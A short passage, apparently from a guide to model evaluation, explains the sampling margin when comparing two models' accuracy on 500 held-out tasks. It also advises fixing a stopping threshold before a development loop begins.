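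Small changes in the trusted score may be due to chance. If two models with about 80% accuracy are each tested on a separate sample of 500 held-out tasks, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of about 5 points. Testing both on the same tasks usually narrows the margin. The developer should decide before the first round how large a drop in the score will stop the loop, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad result once the computing time has been used.
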